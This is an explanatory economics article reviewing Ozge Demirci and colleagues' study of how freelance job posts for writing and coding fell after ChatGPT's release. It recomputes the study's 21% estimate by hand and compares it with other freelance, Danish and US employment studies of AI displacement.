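# Ozge Demirci's Study of Online Freelancers and the Debate over AI Job Displacement

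## What did the study measure, and what did it find?

Online labor platforms are websites, such as Upwork and Freelancer.com, where clients hire freelancers for short, mostly remote jobs. A client writes a job post, which describes the work and gives a budget, and freelancers with the right skills bid on it. The client then picks one of them, or nobody. Because the jobs are small and clients can change their habits within weeks, economists turned to these platforms for early signs of what generative AI would do to paid work. (Generative AI means systems that produce text, code or images on request, such as ChatGPT or Midjourney.)

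Ozge Demirci, an assistant professor at Imperial College London, ran an early study of this kind with two other economists, Jonas Hannane, who works at two institutions in Berlin, and Xinrong Zhu, also of Imperial. Demirci was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard Business School until September 2024, according to Imperial College London's *Dr Ozge Demirci* page. Her name comes first because the three are listed alphabetically, which doesn't indicate that she had a larger role.

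Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, found that job posts for writing and coding fell 21% relative to posts for more manual work within eight months of ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. Management Science printed the paper in October 2025, but the data end in July 2023, so the finding covers only the first months after the release. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) had already reported the same 21% in a February 2024 working paper of the same title, with enough detail in the method and tables to redo the main figure by hand.

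### From job posts to kinds of work

The authors collected the posts on one large platform, which they do not name, from July 2021 to July 2023, and had 1,386,642 after some cleaning. The platform's own categories were too broad for their purpose, so they sorted the posts using 2,712 skill tags, the short labels ("Excel", "Ghostwriting") that clients attach to posts. They built a network in which two tags had a stronger link the more often they appeared in the same post, then ran the Louvain method, an algorithm that divides a network into clusters with many links inside them and few between them. They assigned each post to the cluster that held most of its tags. This gave 42 clusters, which they reduced to 15 by dropping the rare ones and merging three kinds of programming work.

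They kept eight of the 15 and sorted them into three types, partly by judgment. They classed writing, engineering, and software, app and web development as automation-prone. Data entry, audio services and video services were the manual-intensive jobs, which served as the comparison group. They studied the image-generating jobs, graphic design and 3D modeling, separately.

To back up this grouping they used an index of exposure. Exposure is an estimate of how far AI could affect an occupation's tasks, and it leaves open whether AI will replace the workers or help them. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, constructed the index, known as AI Occupational Exposure or AIOE, from human abilities. The US Department of Labor describes every occupation by its use of 52 abilities, among them oral comprehension and arm-hand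 steadiness. Felten and colleagues took crowdsourced ratings of how closely each ability relates to language modeling, and averaged them for each occupation:

AIOE = sum of (relatedness × prevalence × importance) ÷ sum of (prevalence × importance)

Both sums cover the 52 abilities, and prevalence and importance measure how much the occupation relies on each one. Demirci and colleagues then matched each job type by hand to its nearest occupation. Writers score 1.170 and data entry keyers 0.172, with the other types in between. But film and video editors, who are in the manual group, score 0.657, which is closer to application developers (0.882) in the other group than to data entry keyers in their own.

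### The 21%, worked by hand

Posts fell for all eight kinds of work, so a simple before-and-after count would mislead. The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group over the same period and treats only the difference between those changes as the effect. The method depends on the assumption that the two groups would have moved in parallel if ChatGPT had never appeared. Researchers can't observe this, so they can only check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand.

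The authors restricted the sample to fixed-price jobs from the 61 largest countries and counted posts by week, job type and country. With six job types and 108 weeks, that makes 39,528 cells. They took the logarithm of each count, so that equal differences stand for equal proportional changes, and estimated:

log posts = β × (after ChatGPT × automation-prone) + type-and-country effect + week effect + error

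The type-and-country effect absorbs lasting differences, such as American clients always posting more software jobs. The week effect absorbs anything that affects all the work at once, such as Christmas. β then measures the extra change in automation-prone posts after the release.

The working paper gives the average log count for each type before and after, and that is enough to reproduce the result.

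| Job type | AIOE score | Mean log posts before | Mean log posts after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1.170 | 2.23 | 1.74 | −0.49 |
| Software, app and web development | 0.882 | 3.59 | 3.23 | −0.36 |
| Engineering | 0.901 | 1.10 | 0.86 | −0.24 |
| Data entry | 0.172 | 2.08 | 1.84 | −0.24 |
| Audio services | 0.338 | 0.63 | 0.56 | −0.07 |
| Video services | 0.657 | 1.26 | 1.19 | −0.07 |

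The first three changes average −0.363 and the last three average −0.127. The difference is −0.237, close to the authors' estimate of −0.234. That estimate is a difference in logs, so raising *e* to that power converts it to a ratio of 0.79, which is a fall of 21%.

The 21% figure is the fall in automation-prone posts relative to manual-intensive posts, which people who quote it often forget. By the same conversion, automation-prone posts fell by roughly 30% and manual-intensive posts by roughly 12%. The 21% is not the share of writing and coding posts that disappeared, or the share of freelancers who lost work.

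It is also an average over cells of equal weight. Engineering, with 29,009 posts over the two years, counts for as much as software with 483,898, and a small country for as much as a large one. When the authors added the countries together, the estimate grew to −0.291, or 25%. Letting every post count once pulls the other way. The working paper lists each type's share of all posts, and from those shares one can work out that there were 3.83 automation-prone posts for every manual-intensive post before ChatGPT and 3.19 after, a relative fall of 17%. (That last figure is a calculation from the published shares. The authors do not report it.)

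### Results by type, and what happened to the remaining posts

Posts for writing jobs fell most, by 30% relative to the manual-intensive group. Software, app and web development fell 21% and engineering 10%, though the engineering estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Writing comes first under every method, but the order of the other two changes in a negative binomial regression, a model made for counts, where engineering falls 21% and software 16%. This contradicts the authors' statement that the ranking holds under all their methods. The likely reason for the difference is that about half of the engineering cells contain no posts, and estimates based on logarithms are less reliable when many counts are zero.

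For image work, the authors used July 20, 2022 as the starting date, the earliest public release among Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2. Over the following year, job posts fell 17% relative to the manual-intensive group, with graphic design down 18% and 3D modeling down 16%. The fall is 13% if the period ends before ChatGPT's release, which came partway through that year. The 3D modeling result is less certain than the graphic design result because one of the alternative methods shows essentially no effect.

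The study uses job posts, so it measures what clients were looking for. Clients on this platform awarded as few as a quarter of their posts, and concurrent work by Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou measures what freelancers got. The study also can't show what happened to the work when a post is missing, since the client may have used ChatGPT or dropped the project. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) comes closer to showing this. It uses data on thousands of firms' spending on online labor platforms and AI providers from 2021 to 2025, and finds that firms are replacing labor with AI.

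Demirci and colleagues also looked at the posts that still appeared. They included only employers who posted both before and after the release, about 35% of the observations, and compared each employer with itself. On automation-prone posts, the maximum budget rose by $12.67, or 5.7%, relative to manual-intensive ones, and the number of bids per post rose by 8.6%.

The published abstract describes the remaining jobs as more complex and better paid. The working paper measures complexity by the number of skill tags on a post. Its main text gives the increase as 0.51% and its appendix as 2.18%, but only the appendix figure fits the underlying numbers, an increase of just 0.103 tags on a mean of 4.74. The working paper measures pay by the most a client offers to spend, and a rise in the average offer doesn't necessarily mean that anyone pays more for the same task. If clients took their cheapest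 and simplest jobs to ChatGPT, the average budget of the remaining jobs would rise even if clients offered no more for each one.

### The authors' own checks

Standard difference-in-differences can give wrong estimates when the effect varies between groups or over time, so the authors repeated the analysis with two newer methods. Synthetic difference-in-differences weights the comparison series so that together they track the affected group before the event. The other method, by the econometricians Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna, allows for effects that differ across groups and periods. Both give about 16%. The authors call the results highly comparable, which is true of their sign and statistical significance, but there is about as much reason to pick 16% as 21% as the paper's single estimate.

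Before the release, the two groups moved roughly in parallel. A joint test of the monthly differences gives a p-value of 0.18, so it does not reject the assumption. The authors also ran a placebo test, treating November 2021 as ChatGPT's release date. The resulting estimate of −0.068 is statistically insignificant, as it should be, though it has the same sign as the real estimate and is a bit over a quarter of its size.

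The decline also appeared in other versions of the analysis, though its size varied. It was 14% for hourly jobs, which the main sample leaves out, and was significant only at the 10% level. Using jobs that require a freelancer to be physically present as the comparison gives a decline of 31%, but such jobs are barely 1% of the posts.

The authors also recorded how often people searched Google for "ChatGPT" together with the name of a job type, as in "ChatGPT writing", to measure public awareness that ChatGPT could do such work. A rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 8% fewer posts. This is consistent with substitution, meaning that AI did work for which a client would otherwise have paid a person. However, the test adds less evidence than it seems to, because searches for the three manual-intensive types stayed near zero throughout. Much of the result must therefore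 reflect the earlier comparison between the two groups of jobs, with search interest in place of the group label.

### Six job types

The study is less precise than its 39,528 cells suggest, because the cells are far from independent. A change in demand for video work, for example, affects many countries and weeks at once. The authors allow for this by clustering their standard errors by job type, which is the right idea but leaves them with very few clusters. A note in the working paper gives the number of job clusters as eight, but the number of observations matches six, and only four in the regressions for single job types.

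The published estimate is −0.234, with a standard error of 0.084 based on six clusters. A 95% confidence interval calculated from these numbers runs from about −0.45 to −0.02, or a fall of between 36% and 2%. This interval is probably too narrow, because clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters.

In the table above, engineering and data entry both changed by −0.24, so the result is still 21% if data entry is counted among the automation-prone jobs and engineering is moved to the comparison group. Six job types can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. Of these, the authors' division and the swapped one tie for the largest gap, to two decimal places.

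The exclusion of seven job types is a separate concern. The authors left out legal and accounting work because some of it requires credentials, translation because tools like Google Translate had already changed it, and blockchain work because the industry was in a slump. They also left out social media marketing, search engine optimization and statistical analysis because these had not moved in parallel with the comparison group before ChatGPT. Each reason is sensible on its own. When the authors tested five of these types together (all but translation and blockchain), they found no fall relative to manual-intensive jobs, and they read this as evidence that the decline was specific to automation-prone work.

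The index used in the study weakens this evidence. In Felten and colleagues' full list, lawyers score 1.454, statisticians 1.243, and accountants and auditors 1.214, all above writers. If a high AIOE score marks a job as automation-prone, posts for these jobs should have fallen too. Perhaps they did not because clients wanted a credentialed person, or because ChatGPT was bad at statistics in early 2023. Either way, the index did not identify which jobs would decline, and the researchers relied more on their own judgment than on the scores to classify them. In the study's favor, adding the excluded types to the comparison group nearly doubles the number of clusters and gives an estimate of 22%, with a narrower confidence interval.

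### Is data entry a fair comparison?

The comparison group is supposed to be work that ChatGPT barely affected. Audio and video services fit that description reasonably well for 2023. Data entry is harder to defend, because its ten most frequent tags include not only Excel and copy typing but also web scraping and Visual Basic, which are programming.

Its AIOE score is probably low because the index is based on abilities, and typing draws on abilities such as finger dexterity that have little to do with language modeling, even when the finished product is a table that software could fill in. Measures based on tasks suggest higher exposure. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) measures exposure by whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. It counts writing code to replace manual work as directly exposed, and reading text from PDFs as exposed once the model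 can handle images. It also rates data processing as a highly exposed industry. In July 2023, the month the freelance data end, the Pew Research Center (2023) put data entry keyers among the jobs with high exposure to AI.

More recently, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, combined the task ratings of Eloundou and colleagues with records of how people use Claude at work. It ranked data entry keyers among the three most exposed occupations in 2026, with 67% of their work covered. This measure includes only tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rate as feasible for a language model, alone or with added software, so at least two-thirds of a data entry keyer's work must also count as exposed on their scale.

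It is less clear how much of this applied in early 2023. When ChatGPT was released, it accepted only text, so clients could not give it scanned invoices directly, but they could ask it to write a script that collected addresses from a website.

The choice matters a good deal for the result. The following figures are not in the paper. They repeat the arithmetic above with one part of the comparison group at a time:

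| Comparison | All automation-prone | Writing | Software | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry, audio and video | 21% | 30% | 21% | 11% |
| Data entry alone | 12% | 22% | 11% | 0% |
| Audio and video alone | 25% | 34% | 25% | 16% |

Which row is most accurate depends on why data entry posts fell. If clients were giving data entry to ChatGPT, the comparison group was also affected, so 21% is too low and the last row is the better guide. But data entry may have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI that also reduced writing and coding posts, such as clients cutting back on routine desk work after the pandemic. In that case, data entry is the best comparison of the three, and the effect is closer to 12%. The test for parallel movement before the release cannot distinguish these explanations, because it pools the three manual-intensive types. Only the result for writing is large in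 every row.

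## Do exposure forecasts and other freelance studies agree with it?

Within months of ChatGPT's release, economists were forecasting which jobs generative AI would affect, before they had data on what clients and employers did. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou and colleagues rated the tasks of 1,016 US occupations. Three of the four authors were at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Several freelance studies later used these ratings to decide which work to count as affected.

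### What the forecast measured

Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, separately sorted the work into three classes:

- No exposure: a language model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- Direct exposure: a language model alone could at least halve the time a task takes, at equal quality.
- Exposure with added software: the model alone would not save that much time, but a program built on top of it could.

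Equal quality means that the person who receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped.

The authors calculated three scores for each occupation from these classes. Alpha is the share of tasks with direct exposure. Beta also counts tasks that need added software, at half weight, and zeta counts them at full weight. Suppose a copywriter has ten equally important tasks, of which three have direct exposure, four need added software and three have no exposure. Alpha is 3/10 = 0.3, beta is (3 + ½ × 4)/10 = 0.5, and zeta is (3 + 4)/10 = 0.7.

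By the beta score, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half. On the human ratings, the second figure is 3% if one counts no future software and 49% if one counts all of it.

The authors don't predict job losses or give a timeline for adoption. If a copywriter can write a product description in half the time, a client might order twice as many, or might write them with ChatGPT instead of hiring a copywriter. Freelance data can help show which of these happens.

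### Did posts fall more where exposure was higher?

Exposure forecasts agreed with Demirci and colleagues' findings in the study that tests this most directly, *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023). They collected 1.6 million job posts from a leading platform, along with the bids and completed jobs, for September 2021 to August 2023. They left out image work and grouped the rest by similar skill tags into 1,082 submarkets. They then gave each submarket an exposure score from the index by Felten and colleagues, which Demirci and colleagues also used.

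Posts in the more exposed submarkets fell 20% relative to the less exposed ones after ChatGPT's release. The authors report 22.1% because they read the log estimate of −0.221 directly as a percentage. The figures here use the same conversion as Demirci's 21%. The authors also split the submarkets into three levels of exposure and found that posts fell 17% at the middle level and 23% at the highest, relative to the lowest. Replacing Felten's index with Eloundou's ratings gives an overall fall of 21%.

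This helps with one weakness of Demirci's study, which had only six job types. With 1,082 submarkets, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 25%. But the comparison group is still fairly small, because about 85% of the submarkets count as exposed.

Liu's study may not be independent confirmation of Demirci's, either, because both teams may well have studied the same site. The platform in Liu's study had 2,719 skill tags and the one in Demirci's had 2,712, and the studies cover nearly the same two years.

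### How 2% and 21% can both be right

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found a much smaller effect in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*. They followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023 and counted only writing-related work, such as copyediting and proofreading, as affected. Relative to freelancers in less affected occupations, writers got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less. The comparable figure in Demirci's study is the 30% fall in writing posts, so the gap between the two studies is wider than its 21% figure would suggest.

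Part of the gap comes from how Hui and colleagues calculated the 2%. Freelancers in their data started a job only once every two or three months on average, so most monthly counts are zero, and zero has no logarithm. The researchers instead used the inverse hyperbolic sine, which equals zero at zero and behaves like a logarithm for large numbers. Because most of the counts are zero, a change of −0.02 in the average of the transformed counts isn't equivalent to a 2% fall in jobs.

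In their other results, the chance that a writer started any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about 10% of its earlier level, and writers who did find work got 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, these imply that the total number of jobs fell by about 14% (0.90 × 0.953 = 0.86). The authors do not make this rough calculation, and it ignores changes in who was finding work, but it is probably a better guide to the number of jobs lost than the 2% figure.

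The rest of the gap has several likely causes, and the main one is that many job posts never lead to a hire. Clients on Demirci's platform awarded as few as a quarter of their posts. Suppose clients would have awarded 25 of 100 posts, and 21 of the 100 disappear. Freelancers lose no work if all 21 would have gone unawarded, but hires also fall 21% if the losses are spread evenly across posts that would and would not have been awarded.

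Liu and colleagues have posts, completed jobs and earnings for the same platform, so their results show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Measure | Relative fall after ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Job posts | 20% |
| Bids | 15% |
| Completed jobs | 10% |
| Monthly earnings per freelancer, among those who had earned before | 11% |
| Monthly earnings per freelancer, everyone | 2% |

The last row is close to Hui's 2%, though it comes from a study that found a 20% fall in posts. Most freelancers in that row had earned nothing before ChatGPT, so their earnings could not fall. Similarly, many submarkets had only a few completed jobs a month, with little room to fall before reaching zero, which makes the fall in completed jobs look somewhat smaller than it was.

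In *AI and Jobs*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) found a similar gap in another large sample. Jobs per established business writer fell about 8%, while the total number of filled writing jobs on the platform fell about 24%.

Hui's comparison group also makes the estimate smaller. It includes programmers, because only writing counts as affected, whereas Demirci and colleagues class software work as automation-prone. If ChatGPT also reduced demand for programmers, comparing writers with them hides some of the writers' loss. Hui and colleagues acknowledge this and call their estimate a lower bound. Their data also cover only the first five months after ChatGPT's release and leave out writers who had closed their accounts by April 2023, because they come from profiles visible that month.

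Hui and colleagues found no sign that good freelancers were safer. Writers with higher past earnings seem to have lost more, although many of these estimates are imprecise, especially for income. Qiao and colleagues likewise found a larger fall for experienced translators. Perhaps clients saw less reason to pay for the best once ChatGPT could produce something adequate. But part of the pattern may arise because freelancers who rarely get work have less of it to lose.

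### Did coding work fall or rise?

The studies agree that writing and translation declined. Coding is harder, because Qiao and colleagues found the opposite of what Demirci and colleagues did. They compared May to October 2022 with January to October 2023 and used freelancers in construction design as the comparison group. Translators got 9% fewer jobs each and earned 29.7% less, while web developers got 6.4% more jobs and earned 66.5% more. (The earnings figures shouldn't be taken literally. Freelancers started no job in about four of every five months, so these percentages mostly reflect how often people found any work at all.)

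Qiao and colleagues explain the contrast with a simple model of competing freelancers. Suppose AI can do a share *a* of the tasks in a job. A job that used to cost a freelancer *c* in effort now costs (1 − *a*)*c*. But clients' demand for freelancers, S(*a*), shrinks as AI improves, because some clients do the work themselves. With *n* identical freelancers, each one sells:

quantity = [S(*a*) − (1 − *a*)*c*] ÷ [*b*(*n* + 1)]

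Here *b* is how quickly the price falls as freelancers offer more work. Improving AI cuts costs at the constant rate *c* and reduces demand at a rate that the authors assume increases as AI gets better. Freelancers therefore gain from better AI up to some point, which the authors call the inflection point, and lose from every improvement after it. The authors suggest that translation had passed this point by 2023 and web development had not.

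To test the idea, they looked at 13 kinds of work after the release of ChatGPT and again after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The model implies that no kind of work should lose first and gain later, and none did. It also allows for work that gains first and loses later. They put four kinds in this group, including financial planning and contract law, but the later falls in jobs were small and none was statistically significant at the 5% level.

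The comparison group is a bigger problem. Ten of the 13 kinds of work grew relative to construction design, and the largest rise in jobs per freelancer, about 24%, was in photography. ChatGPT can't explain much of that rise. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, matched Eloundou's direct-exposure ratings to Upwork's job categories, and photography scored 0.02, against 0.80 for translation. More likely, construction design had a bad year for unrelated reasons, which would make almost every other kind of work look good by comparison. Web development had the second-smallest rise of the ten, so it would have shown a decline if it had been compared with photography instead.

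Liu and colleagues agree with Demirci about demand. Job posts and completed jobs fell about as much in programming as in other exposed work. Freelancers' bids, however, fell much less in programming. The number of new freelancers did not differ in the same way, so the authors conclude that existing freelancers were moving into programming from other fields. ChatGPT made it easier to write code, and programming jobs on the platform paid about 44% more than others.

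Freelancers with top ratings raised the programming share of their bids by 7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for everyone else. Among people who had earned money before ChatGPT, those who shifted toward programming did not lose a significant amount of earnings, while the rest lost about a fifth. This doesn't show that switching protected anyone's income, since the people who were able to switch may have kept their earnings anyway.

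On balance, the evidence favors a fall in coding posts up to mid-2023. It would be stronger if Qiao and colleagues had counted all the web development jobs on their platform, as they did for writing jobs, but the platform limited how many records they could retrieve.

Demirci's result for image work has less support. Hui and colleagues found about as large a fall among designers as among writers. But Liu and colleagues found essentially no change in posts for image work between July and November 2022, and their estimate rules out a fall of more than about 8%. Demirci and colleagues found a 13% fall over roughly the same months. If the two teams studied the same site, the difference must come from how they grouped and compared the jobs.

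### Where demand grew

All of these falls are relative to other work, so freelancing overall could still have grown. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) show this best in *Winners and losers of generative AI*. They divided more than three million posts on a leading platform, dating from about a year before ChatGPT's release to a year after, into 116 clusters of skills. They then had the language model GPT-4o label each cluster by whether ChatGPT could replace people, would complement them, or would have no effect.

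Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for replaceable skills fell 20% to 50% below the trend it would otherwise have followed, with the largest drop in jobs lasting one to three weeks. CSH's *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?*, a summary from one co-author's research institute, reports that posts for writing "About Us" pages fell by half, translation between Western languages by 30%, and other translation by around 20%. These declines are in the same range as the 30% that Demirci and colleagues found for writing as a whole.

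Total demand on the platform still rose. Posts for machine learning work grew 24%, and those for building AI chatbots nearly tripled. Demirci and colleagues would have missed much of this growth because they merged several kinds of programming into one job type, so a fall in posts for routine websites could offset a boom in posts for chatbots. The new work also went to different people, and demand for beginners fell within the skills that AI complements.

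GPT-4o came out after the period the data cover, so its training text may have included reports about which freelance work was declining. If so, its labels were not purely a forecast. This matters little for writing and translation, which people had named as vulnerable from the start.

### What happened after 2023

Most of these studies end in 2023, when ChatGPT was far less capable than today's models. Siddiq and Zhang's data run to March 2026 and cover 2.26 million Upwork contracts won by 49,610 freelancers who were active in 2022. Contracts in the most exposed category fell 7.0% relative to a category with no exposure, and the relative fall reached 9.6% over the last four quarters. By early 2026, Upwork showed no sign of recovering as people adapted, a possibility Liu and colleagues had raised.

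The 9.6% is a fall in contracts per freelancer, and over half of the quarterly counts are zero, so it probably understates the fall in the same way as Hui's 2%. The sample also leaves out anyone who closed their account before March 2026, which is a more serious gap after three years than after five months. The 9.6% therefore does not mean that the effect was smaller than Demirci and colleagues thought.

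Siddiq and Zhang mainly study how clients choose freelancers. They trained a model to predict each freelancer's contracts from four kinds of information: self-description, credentials, reputation on the platform, and hourly rate. They then calculated each kind's Shapley value, which is how much it changed the prediction, averaged over every combination of the others. After ChatGPT, the combined contribution of the first three fell 7.8% in the most exposed category relative to an unexposed one, while the contribution of hourly rate rose 1.1%. In the last four quarters, the fall was 10.1% and the rise was 1.8%. They conclude that clients now see freelancers as more interchangeable, so they give less weight to quality and more to cost.

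The figures are weaker evidence for this than they look. The four contributions have to add up to predicted contracts, so when contracts fall, the contributions must fall too, as Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge. A profile also indicates a person's occupation. When they paired each freelancer with the one with the most similar self-description, the two worked in the same broad category 57.5% of the time, against 18.6% for random pairs. So the model may have assigned translators' profiles a smaller contribution simply because translators were getting less work, even if clients cared about degrees and reviews as much as ever. Two other results are more persuasive. In exposed categories, freelancers with strong profiles lost some of their advantage in winning contracts, and work shifted toward people who charged less.

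This can be consistent with Demirci's finding that maximum budgets rose 5.7% on the automation-prone posts that remained, because average budgets can rise even while clients pay less for each job. Suppose clients post ten $50 jobs and ten $300 jobs, for an average of $175. If clients use ChatGPT for half of the small jobs and pay 10% less for each remaining job, the average rises to $195.

Liu and colleagues found some evidence for the first part of this. Posts fell 26% in low-budget submarkets and 17% in high-budget ones, and average budgets rose about 6%, though that rise is only weakly significant. So both findings can be true. These studies don't show whether budgets kept rising after 2023, because Siddiq and Zhang have no data on job posts.

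## Does the finding carry over to ordinary employment?

Online labor platforms handle only a small part of paid work, so a fall in freelance job posts matters to most people only if ordinary jobs are likely to decline too.

There is a decent argument that AI will replace freelancers more readily than employees. Companies can drop freelancers more easily. According to *AI's First Substitution*, an article from the economics lab at Ramp, a company that manages business spending, companies pay freelancers no severance, go through no personnel process, and can let a contract expire without posting another. Freelance work also comes already divided into tasks, such as a blog post or a logo, that require little knowledge of the client's business. An employer who wants to replace a staff writer with ChatGPT must first work out which parts of the job it can do, which a freelance client has already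 done by writing the job post.

In *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) accept part of this argument. They consider the platforms particularly responsive to new technology because turnover is high and regulation is light, but they warn that it is hard to generalize from the platforms because they mostly leave out teams and firms. One of the five reviewers, Ole Teutloff, is himself the first author of a large freelance study, so the warning comes in part from someone who uses the method.

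The main difficulty is that an employee's job combines many tasks. Suppose a staff copywriter spends a third of the week on product descriptions and the rest on planning campaigns and checking other people's drafts. If the employer uses ChatGPT for the descriptions, the copywriter has some free time but still has the other work to do, whereas a client who used to pay a freelancer for the same descriptions no longer has a job to post.

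Platform data also miss work that moves elsewhere. A client who stops posting may have started paying a trusted freelancer directly or hired an employee. The effects of AI could also appear late on platforms. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of online freelancing in Kenya, argues that substitution may stay hidden in many parts of the gig economy while platform labor remains cheap and few firms adopt AI. A company that pays a full salary may save more by replacing a worker with AI.

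Even if employers behaved exactly like freelance clients, a fall in hiring would take longer to show up in employment figures. Clients hire a freelancer afresh for every job, so the closest counterpart to a freelance post is a new hire. Suppose a company has 100 writers, a quarter of whom leave each year, and it normally replaces them all. If it cuts hiring by 20%, it takes on 20 people instead of 25 and has 95 writers after one year and about 91 after two. Its headcount would take many years to approach 80. A similar cut on a freelance platform could appear within weeks.

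### No effect on pay or hours in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked directly for effects on employees. They surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including journalists, marketing professionals, software developers and customer support specialists. The latest round, in late 2024, covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The researchers linked the answers to official Danish records of monthly earnings and hours, then compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation before and after ChatGPT's release. They made the same comparison between workplaces that encourage chatbot use and those that don't.

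They found no effect on earnings or hours in either comparison, and could rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after the release. (An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, put the limit at about 1%, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues.) The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day.

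The workplace comparison is more relevant here because the threat to freelancers comes from their clients' use of ChatGPT. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut total hours. People who had worked there before ChatGPT did not lose hours either, whether they stayed or left.

The survey answers fit the argument about bundled tasks. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. About 17% of users at workplaces with active chatbot policies, and 8% elsewhere, also got new work, such as checking AI output.

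However, this design can miss the kind of loss that Demirci and colleagues measured. If small businesses began writing their own advertisements with ChatGPT, marketing agencies would lose work whether or not they used chatbots themselves, and a comparison between agencies would not show the loss. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for this by looking at the 11 occupations together and found that their share of all hours and earnings in Denmark held steady at 20%. A large overall loss is therefore unlikely, but one or two of the occupations could have shrunk without much effect on the total. The data also end in December 2024, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

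### A gap among young workers in the United States

The US evidence is less reassuring for people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as much as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

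Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 4%, so the researchers see no sign of widespread job losses.

The first version of the study, from August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline. Comparing that with today's 19% exaggerates the change, because the authors switched measures. The 13% came from a regression that adjusts for shocks to individual firms. On the current measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025. The new measure is simpler, but it doesn't account for young people in exposed jobs who happened to work at firms struggling for other reasons. The authors still run the firm-adjusted regression, which also shows a relative decline, but they report that it has become more sensitive to how they process the data.

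The gap arose because companies hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs did not leave or lose them at a higher rate than others. The decline is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, rather than to work through tasks with them. Both results would be expected if employers were starting to act like freelance clients, and they are the best evidence that changes on the freelance platforms were an early sign of changes in ordinary employment.

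The people affected are different, however. On Upwork, Hui and colleagues found no sign that a good record protected freelancers, whereas experience does seem to protect employees. This may be because much of what experienced employees know is specific to their company, while top-rated freelancers do the same kind of self-contained work as beginners.

There are two good reasons to doubt the size of the gap. First, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference between the most and least exposed young workers falls from 18 percentage points to 9 and is only weakly significant. That adjustment may remove some of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. Second, the gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large national survey. From 2022 to 2024, it was about 2 points there, which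 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points.

### Other evidence on hiring

Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger also found a decline in junior hiring, using résumés and job postings from US companies between 2015 and 2025. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe the study, companies that adopted generative AI hired fewer junior employees after 2023, while their senior employment kept growing. The decline was largest for graduates of mid-tier universities, with none for those from the top and bottom tiers.

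The Danish results conflict with this. Humlum and Vestergaard also find fewer early-career workers in several exposed occupations, but the decline is no larger at workplaces that encourage chatbot use. Even on the least favorable reading of their estimates, encouraging chatbot use explains less than a quarter of the decline (0.14 of about 0.6 percentage points).

The disagreement may come from how the researchers identify adopters. Hosseini and Lichtinger infer adoption from job ads that ask for generative AI skills, while the Danish researchers asked workers what their employers did. A company that advertises for AI specialists may also be reorganizing in other ways, and many companies use chatbots without mentioning them in an ad. But the Danish comparison would miss an employer that has not yet adopted AI and has stopped hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon.

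Wilbur Xinyuan Chen, Suraj Srinivasan and Saleh Zakerinia studied US job postings, a measure closer to Demirci's. They had ChatGPT rate more than 19,000 tasks in over 900 occupations, then followed nearly all US vacancies from 2019 to March 2025. According to SUFE's *Enhance or Eliminate?* (2026), an article about the research on a Shanghai university's website, postings after ChatGPT's release fell 13% for occupations with many structured, repetitive tasks and grew 20% for those where AI is more likely to assist people. Teutloff and colleagues found a similar split among freelance skills. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs they have little intention of filling, which would hide part of any decline.

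### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

Several of these results rely on comparing outcomes before and after ChatGPT's release, but exposed jobs were already weakening by then. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used US unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad occupation groups. In the more exposed groups, such as computing and office work, the risk began rising in early 2022 and leveled off after ChatGPT's release.

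The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and the authors tested whether this could explain the pattern. Exposed occupations seemed to do much worse after ChatGPT when the model left out interest rates, but the apparent effect of ChatGPT was no longer significant once the model let those occupations respond differently to interest rates.

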